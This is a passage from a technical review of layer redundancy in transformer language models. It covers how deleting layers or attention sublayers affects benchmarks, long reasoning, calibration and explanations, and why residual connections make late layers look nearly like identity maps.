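RoBERTa's middle layers were useful largely because of fine-tuning. But Llama 2 was not fine-tuned for MMLU in these experiments, so its ability to answer from two-thirds of the way through the stack must come from pretraining.

Encoders and decoders also differ in which layers have the highest similarity scores. In BERT, layers 3 and 5 were among those that changed the CLS vector least, whereas in decoders the most similar layers are usually late ones. Gromov and colleagues note that the encoders in Sajjad and colleagues' study had only a few hundred million parameters, so size could explain some of the difference. Zhang and colleagues, who reviewed work on Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi-2 and DeepSeek, also describe the redundancy in language models as mostly in the middle-to-late layers.

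### Attention and MLP sublayers

A layer's attention and MLP sublayers can differ in how dispensable they are. In *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) deleted half of the attention sublayers in Llama-3-70B, which made the model 43.4% faster and reduced its performance by only 1.8%. Deleting MLPs caused catastrophic losses. In an earlier version of the work, *What Matters in Transformers?* (2024), they also deleted both kinds of sublayer together, which let them remove more of the model.

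Tyukin and colleagues compared the options directly by deleting sublayers from about the last third of Llama 2. They averaged scores on HellaSwag, MMLU, the science exam ARC, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

| Deleted from the last third | 7B average | 7B MMLU | 13B average | 13B MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.3 | 46.6 | 58.5 | 55.4 |
| Attention sublayers | 52.5 | 39.4 | 56.8 | 51.3 |
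| MLP sublayers | 43.4 | 43.9 | 48.2 | 53.4 |
| Whole layers | 42.1 | 40.3 | 45.4 | 51.8 |

The averages support He and colleagues' result, but on MMLU, deleting attention did more harm than deleting MLPs in both models. This may be because a model needs attention to retrieve the letter of the right option from earlier in the prompt. The averages also understate the damage from deleting whole layers, because TruthfulQA scores rose as the others fell.

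He et al. argue that attention is redundant because each token attends strongly to only a few others, the tokens' vectors become too similar, and attention's outputs are small. They also found the redundancy throughout training and even in models with random weights, which have learned nothing, so some of it must come from the architecture.

The removable attention sublayers are mostly in the second half of the stack, but the final one is rarely among the easiest to remove. *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization* (2025) ranks all 32 attention sublayers of Llama-3.1-8B by how readily they can be removed, and the final one ranks seventeenth. In Mistral-7B, the final one ranks ninth when the ranking uses web text and sixteenth when it uses Wikipedia articles.

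The retriever E5-Mistral is an exception, since its performance collapsed when half of its attention sublayers were removed. It uses only the last token's vector as its embedding. Lei and colleagues suggest that models averaging all their tokens' vectors are less vulnerable, because the average still includes information from the whole text.

### What the second half contributes

If removing a late layer does little harm, other layers may not be using its output. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested this mostly on Llama 3.1 70B with ten school maths problems, and repeated the main tests on other Llama and Qwen models.

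They first divided the length of each layer's update by the length of the residual stream it was added to. This ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. The direction of the updates also changed near the middle. Most earlier updates pointed partly against the stream, which suggests that they removed information, while later updates pointed partly along it, which suggests that they strengthened what was already there.

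They then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the updates of later layers changed. If uₗ is the normal update of layer l and ūₗ is its update when an earlier layer is missing, the change is

‖uₗ − ūₗ‖ / ‖uₗ‖

For each pair of layers, they took the largest change across all tokens and problems, so that a layer needed only occasionally would still count. Skipping a layer in the first half greatly changed the updates made by later layers, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less.

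The paper's detailed results show that layers in the second half still matter about as much as early ones for the token the model is currently predicting. The abstract reports that skipping late layers has a much smaller effect on output predictions, but that smaller effect is on the tokens after the current one.

To separate the two effects, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only up to a chosen point in the text and examined the predictions after it. Suppose a model has read "The soup was cold but the" and must predict "staff". The late layers at the final "the" matter for that prediction, but skipping a late layer at "soup" and "cold" would barely affect it. Late layers seem to adjust each prediction largely independently of one another. That would help explain why a model can lose one without disrupting the rest, even though each is useful.

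Csordás and colleagues also asked what a deeper model does with its extra layers. They trained linear maps to predict the vectors of the 48-layer Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the 28-layer 1.5B version. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which led the researchers to conclude that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers. The match is suggestive, but different computations can produce similar vectors.

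In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) looked for conditions under which models use more of their layers. They defined effective depth as the point where a model stops building new features and starts refining its prediction, and located that point in three ways. The table gives their estimates, as a share of all layers, for two Qwen 2.5 models on school maths problems.

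| Effective depth ends where | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Updates start to point along the stream | 65% | 73% |
| The gap between the intermediate and final predictions falls below half its maximum | 85% | 91% |
| The intermediate top five tokens overlap the final top five by more than 30% | 96% | 94% |

The share stayed roughly constant from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters under each definition. It did not increase when a model was trained to write long chains of reasoning, or when the task changed from common-sense questions to competition maths. Hu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models improve by working through more tokens rather than by using more layers for each token.

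However, the three definitions give different estimates of how much of the model is underused. For the 32B model, the share of layers beyond the effective depth is 27% by the first definition and 6% by the third. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the measures are unstable. For one 1.5B model, the second definition gave 7% on school maths and 89% on competition maths. These results are better evidence that later layers do something different from earlier ones than they are for any particular figure for wasted layers.

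### Different tests select different layers

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) asked in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* whether the same layers remain removable when the test changes. They deleted seven or nine layers from Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B without fine-tuning, choosing the layers either to keep perplexity low on web text or to preserve the model's preference for correct answers to common-sense questions.

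The first method mostly chose unbroken runs of middle-to-late layers, while the second chose layers scattered more widely through the stack. Deleting seven layers from Llama 3.1 with the first method raised its average perplexity on three text collections from 10.3 to about 20. With the second method, the best of seven search procedures gave a perplexity of 166.

Kim and colleagues conclude that redundancy is not a fixed property of a pretrained model. They changed both the measure and the sample text between the two methods, so they can't separate the effects of these changes. They also used only 64 samples and one random seed. Still, the gap in perplexity is too large to treat the two sets of layers as interchangeable.

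Newer models may also have fewer redundant layers. Kim and colleagues and Men and colleagues each deleted seven of 32 layers from a Llama model, and their evaluations share five common-sense and science tests. On those tests, Llama-2-7B's average score fell from 69.0 to 60.9. Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 74.5 to 60.2, erasing its advantage over the older model, even with the best of seven search procedures and with layers chosen for common-sense questions. The two groups used different selection methods and test set-ups, but the larger loss is consistent with the finding in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* that newer decoders have less layer redundancy.

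## Tests on which small deletions do large damage

Since 2025, researchers have found that much smaller deletions produce sharper contrasts between tests than the one between Llama 2's MMLU score and its perplexity. Removing two of a reasoning model's 36 layers can make it fail most of the competition maths problems it used to solve, while only slightly lowering its score on multiple-choice exam questions.

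### Picking an answer and writing one

Evaluation programs usually score a multiple-choice question by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the options, so the right option only has to outrank a few others. Suppose the full model gives "B" a probability of 80% and each of the other three letters 5%. After a deletion, "B" gets 4%, the other letters get 1% each, and the remaining 93% goes to tokens that aren't answers. The program still marks the question as correct, but if the same model had to write its answer, it would usually write something else.

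*The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) tested the effect of pruning, or removing parts of a trained model, on questions that the full model could answer both by writing the answer and by picking it from a list. The pruned models often failed to write the answer but still picked it from the list. In these cases, the models kept some information about the answer, but it was no longer their most likely output.

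Small errors also add up over long answers. Suppose a solution takes 50 steps and every step has to be right. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish correctly 61% of the time, since 0.99⁵⁰ is 0.61. If a deletion lowers the success rate per step to 95%, the model will finish correctly only 8% of the time. A test of single steps would show a loss of four percentage points. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and never corrected. A model that checks its work would do better, and one thrown off by its own mistakes would do worse.

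Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, deleted one layer at a time from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and scored the same MMLU questions in both ways. When they compared option probabilities, only the first few layers mattered. When the models wrote their answers, deleting middle and late layers also lowered scores substantially. Some of these drops may have little to do with knowledge or reasoning, because a model can choose the right option and still be marked wrong for using the wrong format or failing to stop.

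Song and colleagues also used GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems that models answer by writing out a solution. In Qwen3 8B, deleting certain single layers, such as 6, 23 or 35 (the last layer, counting from 0), lowered accuracy sharply, by more than 50 points in the worst cases. In layer 35, removing certain single attention heads lowered accuracy by about 60 points, while removing most of the others had little or no effect.

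Song and colleagues found that deleting early and middle layers harmed GSM8K performance most in Llama 3.1 8B and in a version of it trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. These results fit less well with their conclusion that reasoning relies heavily on deeper layers.

### Long reasoning after losing one or two layers

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before giving an answer, and they normally do better when allowed to write more. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, studied how layer removal affects this improvement. They used Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B, a 28-layer model fine-tuned on a thousand worked solutions. They removed layers in three ways: choosing those with the lowest Block Influence, cutting from the end while keeping the last layer, and merging similar neighbouring layers with a method called LaCo. Their hardest test was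 AIME24, the 30 problems from a 2024 American maths competition.

With one layer removed from Qwen3-8B, average accuracy on AIME24 across the three methods rose from 35% with 512 tokens of reasoning to 45% with 8,192. With two layers removed, it rose from 8% to 15%, so the extra reasoning did not make up for the second missing layer.

Wang and colleagues also state that removing a single layer causes performance on AIME24 to collapse. This claim fits s1.1-7B better than Qwen3-8B. With one layer removed, Qwen3-8B still benefited from longer reasoning and roughly matched the full model on a set of graduate-level science questions.

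The shortened models often got stuck in loops. Wang and colleagues counted a text as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least ten times. The share of looping answers from Qwen3-8B rose from 10% to 40% after they removed one layer chosen by Block Influence, and to 100% after two. One problem was to find the smallest prime p whose square divides n⁴ + 1 for some n, and then the smallest such n. The shortened s1.1-7B correctly found that p is 17, then kept repeating that 17 divides 83,521 − 17.

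Fine-tuning on worked solutions nearly eliminated these loops but did not restore the reasoning. The same model then answered the problem without looping, but it chose 11 as the prime and gave 5 as the final answer instead of 110. Penalising repeated tokens didn't help either. With one layer removed from Qwen3-8B, the strongest penalty lowered accuracy on AIME24 from 48% to 12%.

Other ways of shrinking a model also cause loops. According to *From LLMs to LRMs* (2026), methods that skip about 20% of the layers, choosing different ones for each input, can make reasoning models repeat themselves until they reach the length limit. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) found that removing individual weights, rather than whole layers, makes reasoning models repeat themselves too.

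The damage to reasoning depends heavily on which layers are removed. Wang and colleagues lightly retrained each shortened Qwen3-8B on a thousand examples at five learning rates. The table shows the best AIME24 score for each version.

| How they removed the layers | 1 removed | 2 removed |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest Block Influence: layer 20, then 17 | 43% | 20% |
| From the end, keeping the last layer: 34, then 33 | 60% | 57% |
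| Merging with LaCo | 27% | 17% |

Qwen3-8B did much better without layers 33 and 34 than without two middle layers, even though the middle layers changed their input less. This suggests that late layers can be comparatively easy to remove even on tests of long reasoning. But the evidence is limited because Wang and colleagues picked the best learning rate using the same 30 problems they tested on. At the other four rates, the version without layers 33 and 34 scored between 20% and 47%.

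Wang and colleagues also deleted each layer in turn and found that almost all contributed to long reasoning. They acknowledge that retraining on a much larger scale might recover what their fine-tuning could not.

### Arithmetic, code and summaries

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, tested how much lost performance a shortened model could recover through retraining on a single processor. They trained it on the full model's responses to about 90,000 prompts. The table shows the shortened model's score as a share of the full model's, after they removed the layers with the lowest Block Influence and retrained the rest. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ test whether a model can write working Python code, and XSUM tests whether it can summarize news articles.

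| Model | Layers removed | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | XSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 of 32 | 93% | 81% | 73% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 of 32 | 82% | 66% | 53% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 of 32 | 76% | 63% | 39% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2 of 28 | 88% | 69% | 71% | 91% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5 of 28 | 54% | 41% | 50% | 82% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7 of 28 | 33% | 28% | 40% | 86% |

Llama without eight layers kept 98% of its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, but only 39% of its score on MBPP+, a coding test. Multiple-choice scores can also drop sharply. Qwen without seven layers kept about 80% of its average score on seven multiple-choice tests, but its MMLU score fell from about 74 to 40.

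Whether the last two layers could be removed depended on both the model and the task. Without them, Llama kept only 4% of its XSUM score, even after retraining, but 87% of its GSM8K score. Qwen kept 93% of its XSUM score and 95% of its HumanEval+ score, so its last two layers were a better choice for removal than the two with the lowest Block Influence.

Training on GSM8K problems helped but did not fully restore the models' scores. Shrestha and colleagues removed about a quarter of each model's layers and retrained all the remaining weights on solutions written by the full model. Llama's score rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the full model. Qwen's rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%. Llama reached 60.1% on GSM8K, still without eight of its layers, when they trained it on the general prompts instead, so these figures are not upper limits on recovery. Ten times as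 much general training data also raised Qwen's GSM8K score but lowered its scores on MBPP+ and XSUM.

Much more retraining may not repair the damage either. Shrestha and colleagues tested Minitron, a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose developers had removed half the layers and retrained the rest on about 94 billion tokens. After further fine-tuning, it scored only 23.9% on GSM8K. This is weaker evidence about small deletions because Minitron lost far more layers. Its developers also report better results after additional stages of training.

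Compounding errors can't explain all of the damage, because the shortened models also failed at single steps. One model had to work out how many eggs 32 chickens lay in a week if each lays six a day. It set up the problem correctly but calculated 32 × 6 as 364 and then 364 × 7 as 2,448. Shrestha and colleagues tested arithmetic separately from writing by giving Qwen short sums such as (7 + 5) − 6. They checked whether the right digit was the model's most probable next token, then had the model write out its answer freely.

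| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right digit most probable | Right answer in free writing |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 96% | 80% |
| Without seven layers | 37% | 22% |
| Without seven layers, retrained | 74% | 59% |

Free writing lowered scores by about 15 points in every version, so most of the drop on this test came from worse arithmetic. But these answers were short, so the result is weak evidence of how errors build up over thousands of tokens.

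Qwen also became worse at closing brackets, which helps explain the damage to code. The full model supplied the right bracket for 85% of Python expressions that each lacked one final bracket. Removing seven layers reduced this to 40%, and retraining raised it only to 49.5%.

Shrestha and colleagues then examined 100 wrong GSM8K answers from the full Qwen model and 100 from the shortened, retrained one. Logic errors accounted for 67 of the first set and 66 of the second, while purely arithmetic errors rose from 14 to 23. They conclude, correctly, that calculation errors cause a larger share of the failures after pruning. But the shortened model makes far more errors of both kinds. Combined with the two models' overall scores, these counts imply that logic errors rose from about 7 to 47 per hundred questions and purely arithmetic errors from about 1.5 to 16, so most of the additional wrong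 answers came from faulty reasoning.

### Confidence and explanations

Removing layers can also affect a model's confidence and the reasons for its answers, even if the answers stay the same. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention sublayers, without retraining, from five models with between 4 and 8 billion parameters. They tested the models on eight datasets of questions and short texts to classify. Removing up to eight sublayers usually lowered accuracy by less than six points.

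Expected calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. It sorts predictions into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting larger groups more. If a model is 90% confident on each of 100 questions but gets only 70 right, its calibration error on those questions is 20 points. Removing attention sublayers tended to make calibration worse in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset. The exceptions were mostly in the two Qwen3 models, whose calibration improved on sentiment tasks.

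Khan and Tiwari's encoder had a similar problem after losing its last six layers. In both cases, accuracy barely changed, but a user who relied on the model's confidence to decide which answers to check would be worse off.

Tropeano and colleagues studied explanations from LIME and Kernel SHAP, two standard methods that estimate how much each input token contributed to a prediction. An explanation is faithful if the tokens it ranks highest are the ones the model relied on. One way to check is to delete those tokens and measure how far the model's confidence in its original answer falls. Comprehensiveness is the average fall over deletions of 10% to 50% of the tokens. Removing eight attention sublayers from Llama-2-7B lowered accuracy on yes/no questions only from 77.7% to 76.5%, but comprehensiveness under LIME fell from 0.28 to 0.11.

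Tropeano and colleagues interpret such falls in comprehensiveness as less faithful explanations, but acknowledge that a general loss of confidence may be part of the cause. Suppose deleting the key words lowers the full model's confidence from 95% to 55%. If a shortened model starts at 75% and also falls to 55%, its comprehensiveness is half as high (20 points instead of 40), even though it may rely on the same words.

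A second measure, sufficiency, is how much the model's confidence falls when it sees only the top-ranked tokens. A lower value means a more faithful explanation. Sufficiency also tended to fall, as it would if the models had simply become less confident. The calibration results are therefore easier to interpret than the faithfulness results.

### Choosing layers for one test and using another

In *ElastiFormer*, Liu, Sui and colleagues (2024) skipped random MLP sublayers and attention heads in Gemma 2 2B and found that performance declined differently on maths problems and code, an early sign that redundancy depends on the data. Kim and colleagues found that they selected neighbouring layers when they used perplexity and scattered ones when they used common-sense questions. They make the stronger claim that redundancy is a property of the combination of a model, an objective and a dataset.

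Kim and colleagues used seven search methods to choose which layers to delete. The simplest deletes each layer separately, measures the damage, and then removes the layers whose deletion did the least damage. Greedy search deletes the least important layer, retests the rest, and repeats. Beam search does the same but keeps the five best partial choices at each stage. The other four include a genetic algorithm and Bayesian optimisation, which test many complete sets of layers.

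Each of the seven methods was run under both objectives. Even when the objective was perplexity, removing seven layers with the best method raised average perplexity from 10.2 to 19.4 in Llama 3 8B and from 15.6 to 22.9 in Qwen3 8B. The increase in Llama 3.1 8B was similar to that in Llama 3 8B.

The table shows how Llama 3.1 8B scored after the simplest method removed seven layers under each objective. All scores except perplexity are percentages. WinoGrande tests whether a model can choose which of two nouns fits a sentence, and PIQA tests knowledge of everyday physical tasks.

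| Test | Full model | Layers chosen by perplexity | Layers chosen by common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 10.3 | 21.0 | 166.3 |
| WinoGrande | 74.6 | 55.4 | 66.6 |
| BoolQ | 83.0 | 62.6 | 73.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 54.9 | 36.4 | 43.0 |
| HellaSwag | 79.3 | 62.1 | 63.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 82.5 | 64.1 | 58.8 |
| PIQA | 81.1 | 75.0 | 69.0 |

Neither set of layers was better to remove on every test. Choosing layers by the common-sense questions gave scores 11 points higher on WinoGrande and BoolQ but six points lower on PIQA, which is also a common-sense test. The contrast was more extreme in Qwen3 8B, where removing seven layers chosen by greedy search on the questions lowered the BoolQ score only from 86.6 to 86.4 but raised perplexity from 15.6 to 994.

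Some dependence on the test is trivial, because almost any layer is redundant if the task is easy enough. It matters more whether the same layers are the safest to remove under different measures. For perplexity, Kim and colleagues' results clearly suggest that they are not, since changing the objective usually mattered far more than changing the search method.

The evidence is weaker for average accuracy on the common-sense tests. Changing the objective moved the average by at most 5.8 points, while changing the search method moved it by up to 7.5. With the best of the seven methods under each objective, choosing layers by accuracy on the questions instead of perplexity improved the average by only about 1.3 points across the three models and two deletion sizes. When seven layers were removed from Qwen3 8B, the best set chosen by perplexity scored 62.4 on the questions, compared with 61.0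 for the best set chosen by the questions. Layers that were safe to remove for predicting text were thus nearly as safe to remove for these questions, but layers that were safe to remove for the questions were often less safe for predicting text.

More elaborate searches improved the results only slightly. On Llama 3 8B, the simplest method took about nine minutes to use the questions to choose seven layers to remove, and the shortened model averaged 58.0. Beam search took almost four hours, and its model averaged 60.1.

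If the objective determines which layers are redundant, different search methods should choose similar layers once the objective is fixed. Kim and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard score, the number of layers that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. Two random sets of seven layers out of 32 would score about 0.12. With perplexity as the objective, the average score was 0.63 for the two Llama models but only 0.36 for Qwen3, where the seven methods had no chosen layer in common. With the common-sense questions as the objective, the average across all three models was 0.51.

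The methods therefore agreed much more than chance would predict, but they did not settle on a single set. Some of this agreement came from the methods' design. The genetic algorithm and Bayesian optimisation both started from the single-layer scores that the simplest method uses, and greedy and beam search often gave identical results. Kim and colleagues report no Jaccard score for sets chosen under different objectives, which would have been the most direct test of their claim.

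The three models tested also had about 8 billion parameters each. In Gromov and colleagues' experiments, the larger Llama-2 models tolerated more deletion, so different objectives might more often lead to the same layers being removed from a larger model.

Kim and colleagues changed the objective and the data together. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues changed only the sample text and always ranked layers by Block Influence, which helps to separate the two effects. In Qwen3-8B, the first three layers to remove were 20, 17 and 21 with books, but 2, 3 and 1 with AIME problems. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first seven were layers 22 to 28 with both texts, in a slightly different order. Changing the data alone can therefore greatly change which layers seem redundant in one model but have little effect in another.

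## Why residual connections can make late layers close to the identity

Which layers can be removed depends on the model, test and text, but in many models they are late layers, where each layer's output is also most like its input. This similarity arises partly because each layer adds to a running sum, and an addition of a given size changes the sum proportionally less when the sum is already large. This effect explains much of the similarity in decoder language models, but much less in RoBERTa and ALBERT, which normalise the sum after every addition. It can't explain why ELECTRA's performance depends on its last layers.

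### Adding equal updates to a growing sum

Let hₗ be a token's vector after layer l and fₗ the update that layer l adds. Ignoring normalisation and the starting embedding,

hₗ = f₁ + f₂ + … + fₗ

Suppose every update has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others, so that each layer adds something wholly new. The squared length of a sum of perpendicular vectors is the sum of their squared lengths, so hₗ has length √l. The next layer's update is at right angles to hₗ, so the dot product of hₗ and hₗ₊₁ is just hₗ·hₗ, which is l. Therefore

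cos(hₗ, hₗ₊₁) = l / (√l × √(l + 1)) = √(l/(l + 1))

| Step | Cosine similarity | Angle | Block Influence of the second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 to 2 | 0.71 | 45° | 0.29 |
| Layer 2 to 3 | 0.82 | 35° | 0.18 |
| Layer 11 to 12 | 0.96 | 17° | 0.04 |
| Layer 23 to 24 | 0.98 | 12° | 0.02 |

Layer 24 is almost an identity layer by these scores, but its update has the same length as layer 1's and contains nothing that was already in the stream. If the output head used only the direction of f₂₄, deleting layer 24 would remove all the information the head uses.

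Block Influence also gives different scores to layers that contribute equally. Removing any one update from h₂₄, whether f₂ or f₂₄, leaves a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the full sum. But layer 2 has fourteen times the Block Influence of layer 24, so a method that deletes the lowest-scoring layers would delete layer 24 first.

This toy model gives a baseline for real measurements. In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) report that nearly half the layers of Qwen3-8B have an angular distance below 0.2 from the layer before, and they take such similarity as a sign of redundancy. In the toy model, the distance is below 0.2 for every layer from the third onwards.

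A late layer can still change the stream's direction sharply if it writes a longer update. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) estimates that after L independent updates of length 1, a layer needs an update of length about √L to overwrite what the stream holds. To turn the stream by 45°, as layer 2 does, layer 24 would need an update of length 4.8.

### An effective depth below two

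*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) extends this calculation to CKA. If all layers' updates vary equally across examples and are uncorrelated with one another, the CKA between layer i and a later layer j is i/j, the square of the cosine above. In a 24-layer model, layers 1 and 10 would have a CKA of 0.10, while layers 15 and 24, also nine layers apart, would have a CKA of 0.63. Late layers therefore look similar on a CKA map even when none of them repeats another. But this similarity fades gradually with distance, so it can't produce the sharp boundary in fine-tuned RoBERTa, where the early layers also resembled one another.

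Gahtan and colleagues summarise a whole CKA map in one number, which they call effective depth. (Hu and colleagues' measure of the same name is a different one.) For a model with L layers, let ρ(k) be the average CKA between layers that are k apart. Then

D = L / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) ρ(k))

with the sum running from k = 1 to L − 1. This is the same as dividing 1 by the average CKA over all L² ordered pairs of layers, counting each layer's pairing with itself. If all the layers are identical by CKA, D is 1. If they are all unrelated, D is L.

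For the toy model, the average is easy to calculate. Layer j's scores with the layers before it are 1/j, 2/j and so on up to (j − 1)/j, which add up to (j − 1)/2. Summing over all the layers, counting each pair in both orders and adding L self-pairings gives a total of L(L + 1)/2. Dividing L² by this total gives

D = 2L / (L + 1)

A model in which every layer adds something new thus has an effective depth below 2, however many layers it has. Gahtan and colleagues compared this reference value with measurements from 16 decoder language models on 10,000 passages of educational web text. They averaged the token vectors in each passage. The table gives five of the results.

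| Model | Layers | Reference | Measured effective depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 1.92 | 1.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 1.94 | 1.47 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 1.94 | 1.15 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 1.97 | 1.34 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 1.96 | 2.30 |

Fifteen of the 16 models fell 21–44% below the reference. The exception, Gemma-3-12B, has unusually long vectors at the first position. It also fell below the reference when Gahtan and colleagues gave all the token vectors the same length before averaging them.

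They replaced the reference's assumptions with measurements one at a time to find out why the models fall below it. Neither using each model's actual update sizes nor including the starting vector closed the gap. When they also used the measured similarity between updates, the new reference fell below the measured effective depth in all 16 models. Most of the gap therefore comes from correlated updates, meaning that later layers partly extend what earlier ones added. This is consistent with Csordás and colleagues' finding that later updates point partly along the residual stream.

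Llama-3.1-8B's effective depth is under 5% of its number of layers, but Gahtan and colleagues reject the conclusion that the other 95% are wasted. A 32-layer model would reach only 6% even if every layer's update were entirely new. Correlated updates can also be useful. If four layers each push a review's margin further in the right direction, their updates are correlated, but each one makes the answer more certain.

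Models with random weights score in the same low range as trained ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio of effective depth to number of layers is 0.046 after training and 0.035 with random weights. Training does affect the ratio, lowering it from 0.063 to 0.045 for Qwen3.5-2B, but the ratio is small mostly because residual connections add vectors together. Effective depth is also a poor guide to which layers to delete. When Gahtan and colleagues ranked layers by how much each one affected it, the ranking was worse for pruning than Block Influence.

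Among five Qwen3.5 models, those with lower ratios had higher MMLU scores, so a low ratio doesn't go with poor performance either. This is weak evidence that a low ratio is good, because the larger models have more layers, and adding layers automatically lowers the ratio.

### Norm growth in pre-norm models

The toy model assumes that updates stay the same length, and there is some reason to expect this in pre-norm models. Each sublayer receives a normalised copy of the stream, so its input is about as long at layer 30 as at layer 3. Unless later sublayers have larger weights or normalisation scales, their updates will be about as long too. Normalisation does not shorten the stream itself. An update of length 10 at right angles to the stream turns it by 45° if the stream has length 10, but by less than 6° if it has length 100.

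A late layer could compensate by writing longer updates, but *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) describes two obstacles. Longer updates require larger weights, which training usually penalises through weight decay. Normalisation also removes the length of each token's vector from the layer's input. If the vectors for "soup" and "the" point in the same direction but have lengths of 50 and 200, they lead to much the same update, which changes the direction of "soup" about four times as much as that of "the". Figliolia and Millidge regard this as an architectural flaw, though they accept that small late updates may also reflect useful refinement.

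Sun and colleagues call the weak contribution of late layers the curse of depth, and trace it to pre-norm in two steps. The first concerns the variance of the stream's entries, σ², which is proportional to its squared length if their mean is zero. Adding an update increases the variance by the update's own variance, plus a term for any correlation between the update and the stream. If updates keep a constant size, this gives

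σ²ₗ₊₁ ≈ σ²ₗ (1 + c/σₗ)

where c is a constant. Sun and colleagues conclude that the variance grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth.

The second step concerns each layer's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how every output number responds to a small change in every input number. In a pre-norm layer, the residual connection contributes the identity matrix I, and the sublayer contributes a second term. Because normalisation divides by σ, the second term shrinks as the stream grows. Multiplying the layers together gives a limit on how strongly the final output y can respond to the first input:

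‖∂y/∂x₁‖ ≤ product over layers of (1 + A/σₗ + B/σₗ²)

where A and B depend on the weights. If the variance grows exponentially, this product stays below a fixed number at any depth, from which Sun and colleagues infer that very deep layers are nearly identity maps.

The residual stream's variance cannot grow exponentially with depth if the updates stay the same size. If no update is longer than u, each layer adds at most u to the stream's length, so the variance grows at most with the square of depth. Exponential growth requires updates that lengthen in proportion to the stream, so the updates do not become small relative to it.

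With quadratic growth, each late layer's Jacobian still approaches the identity because A/σₗ still shrinks. But the product no longer has a fixed upper bound, and the second half of the stack can multiply it by about the same factor however deep the model is. A run of late layers can therefore matter even if each layer is close to the identity.

A layer can also have a Jacobian close to I and still change its input a lot. If a layer adds the same large vector to every input, a small change in the input passes through unaltered, so the Jacobian is exactly I even though the output may be far from the input.

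Measurements are broadly consistent with this explanation. In a 12-layer Llama-style model with 130 million parameters, Sun and colleagues found that the variance after the last layer rose to about 175 over 10,000 training steps, while it stayed fairly steady in the early layers. In Llama-2-7B, the later layers' Jacobians looked increasingly like the identity, with large values on the diagonal and values near zero elsewhere. These Jacobians were averaged over tokens, so off-diagonal values with opposite signs could have cancelled. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) compared pre-norm models with 12 to 32 layers and also found that the deeper models used their layers less effectively.

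Trained models partly compensate for the growth of the residual stream. Srivastava and Kanan examined the learned scale that normalisation applies to each sublayer's input. In Llama-2-7B, the scale before the MLP grows almost steadily with depth, which gives later MLPs a longer input vector and lets them produce longer updates. They found the same pattern across 16 language models and interpret it as a code that marks each layer's position, regarding norm growth as something the model uses. A simpler possibility is that the scales grow because later updates have to be longer to have any effect.

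Csordás and colleagues measured a sudden drop in relative update size around the middle of Llama 3.1 70B, which the growing sum also can't explain. If constant-sized updates were added to a growing stream, the ratio of update to stream would fall from the start, and most steeply in the first few layers, so something else must change around the middle. Sun and colleagues proposed scaling down the normalised inputs of later layers to slow the growth, but *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that this did not discernibly increase how much of their depth the models used.

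### What a deletion changes further up

The effect of deleting a layer depends on the layers after it as well as on its own update. Suppose layer k is missing from a model with L layers. Write f′ⱼ for the update that a later layer j makes when it receives the altered stream. The final vector then changes by

−fₖ + the sum of (f′ⱼ − fⱼ) over all layers j after k

The first term is the deleted layer's missing update, and the rest is the error this causes in later layers. In a 12-layer encoder, deleting layer 2 alters the input of ten later layers, deleting layer 11 alters the input of one, and deleting layer 12 alters none.

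Each layer's input includes what earlier layers added, so removing a layer also affects the layers after it. Without this effect, a layer's position would matter less. Gromov and colleagues point out that if the updates were numerous and independent, a model could lose any few of them without much harm. RoBERTa's dependence on layer 1, which has eleven layers after it, is consistent with the effect on later layers.

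Truncation cannot disrupt the input to later layers, because no later layers remain. ELECTRA still fails when truncated, so the updates its removed layers would have made must themselves matter.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, described the effect of a deletion by counting paths. At each layer, information can pass through the layer or go around it along the residual connection. With two layers, there are four routes: around both, through the first only, through the second only, or through both. If the layers were linear, the output would be exactly the sum of the four results:

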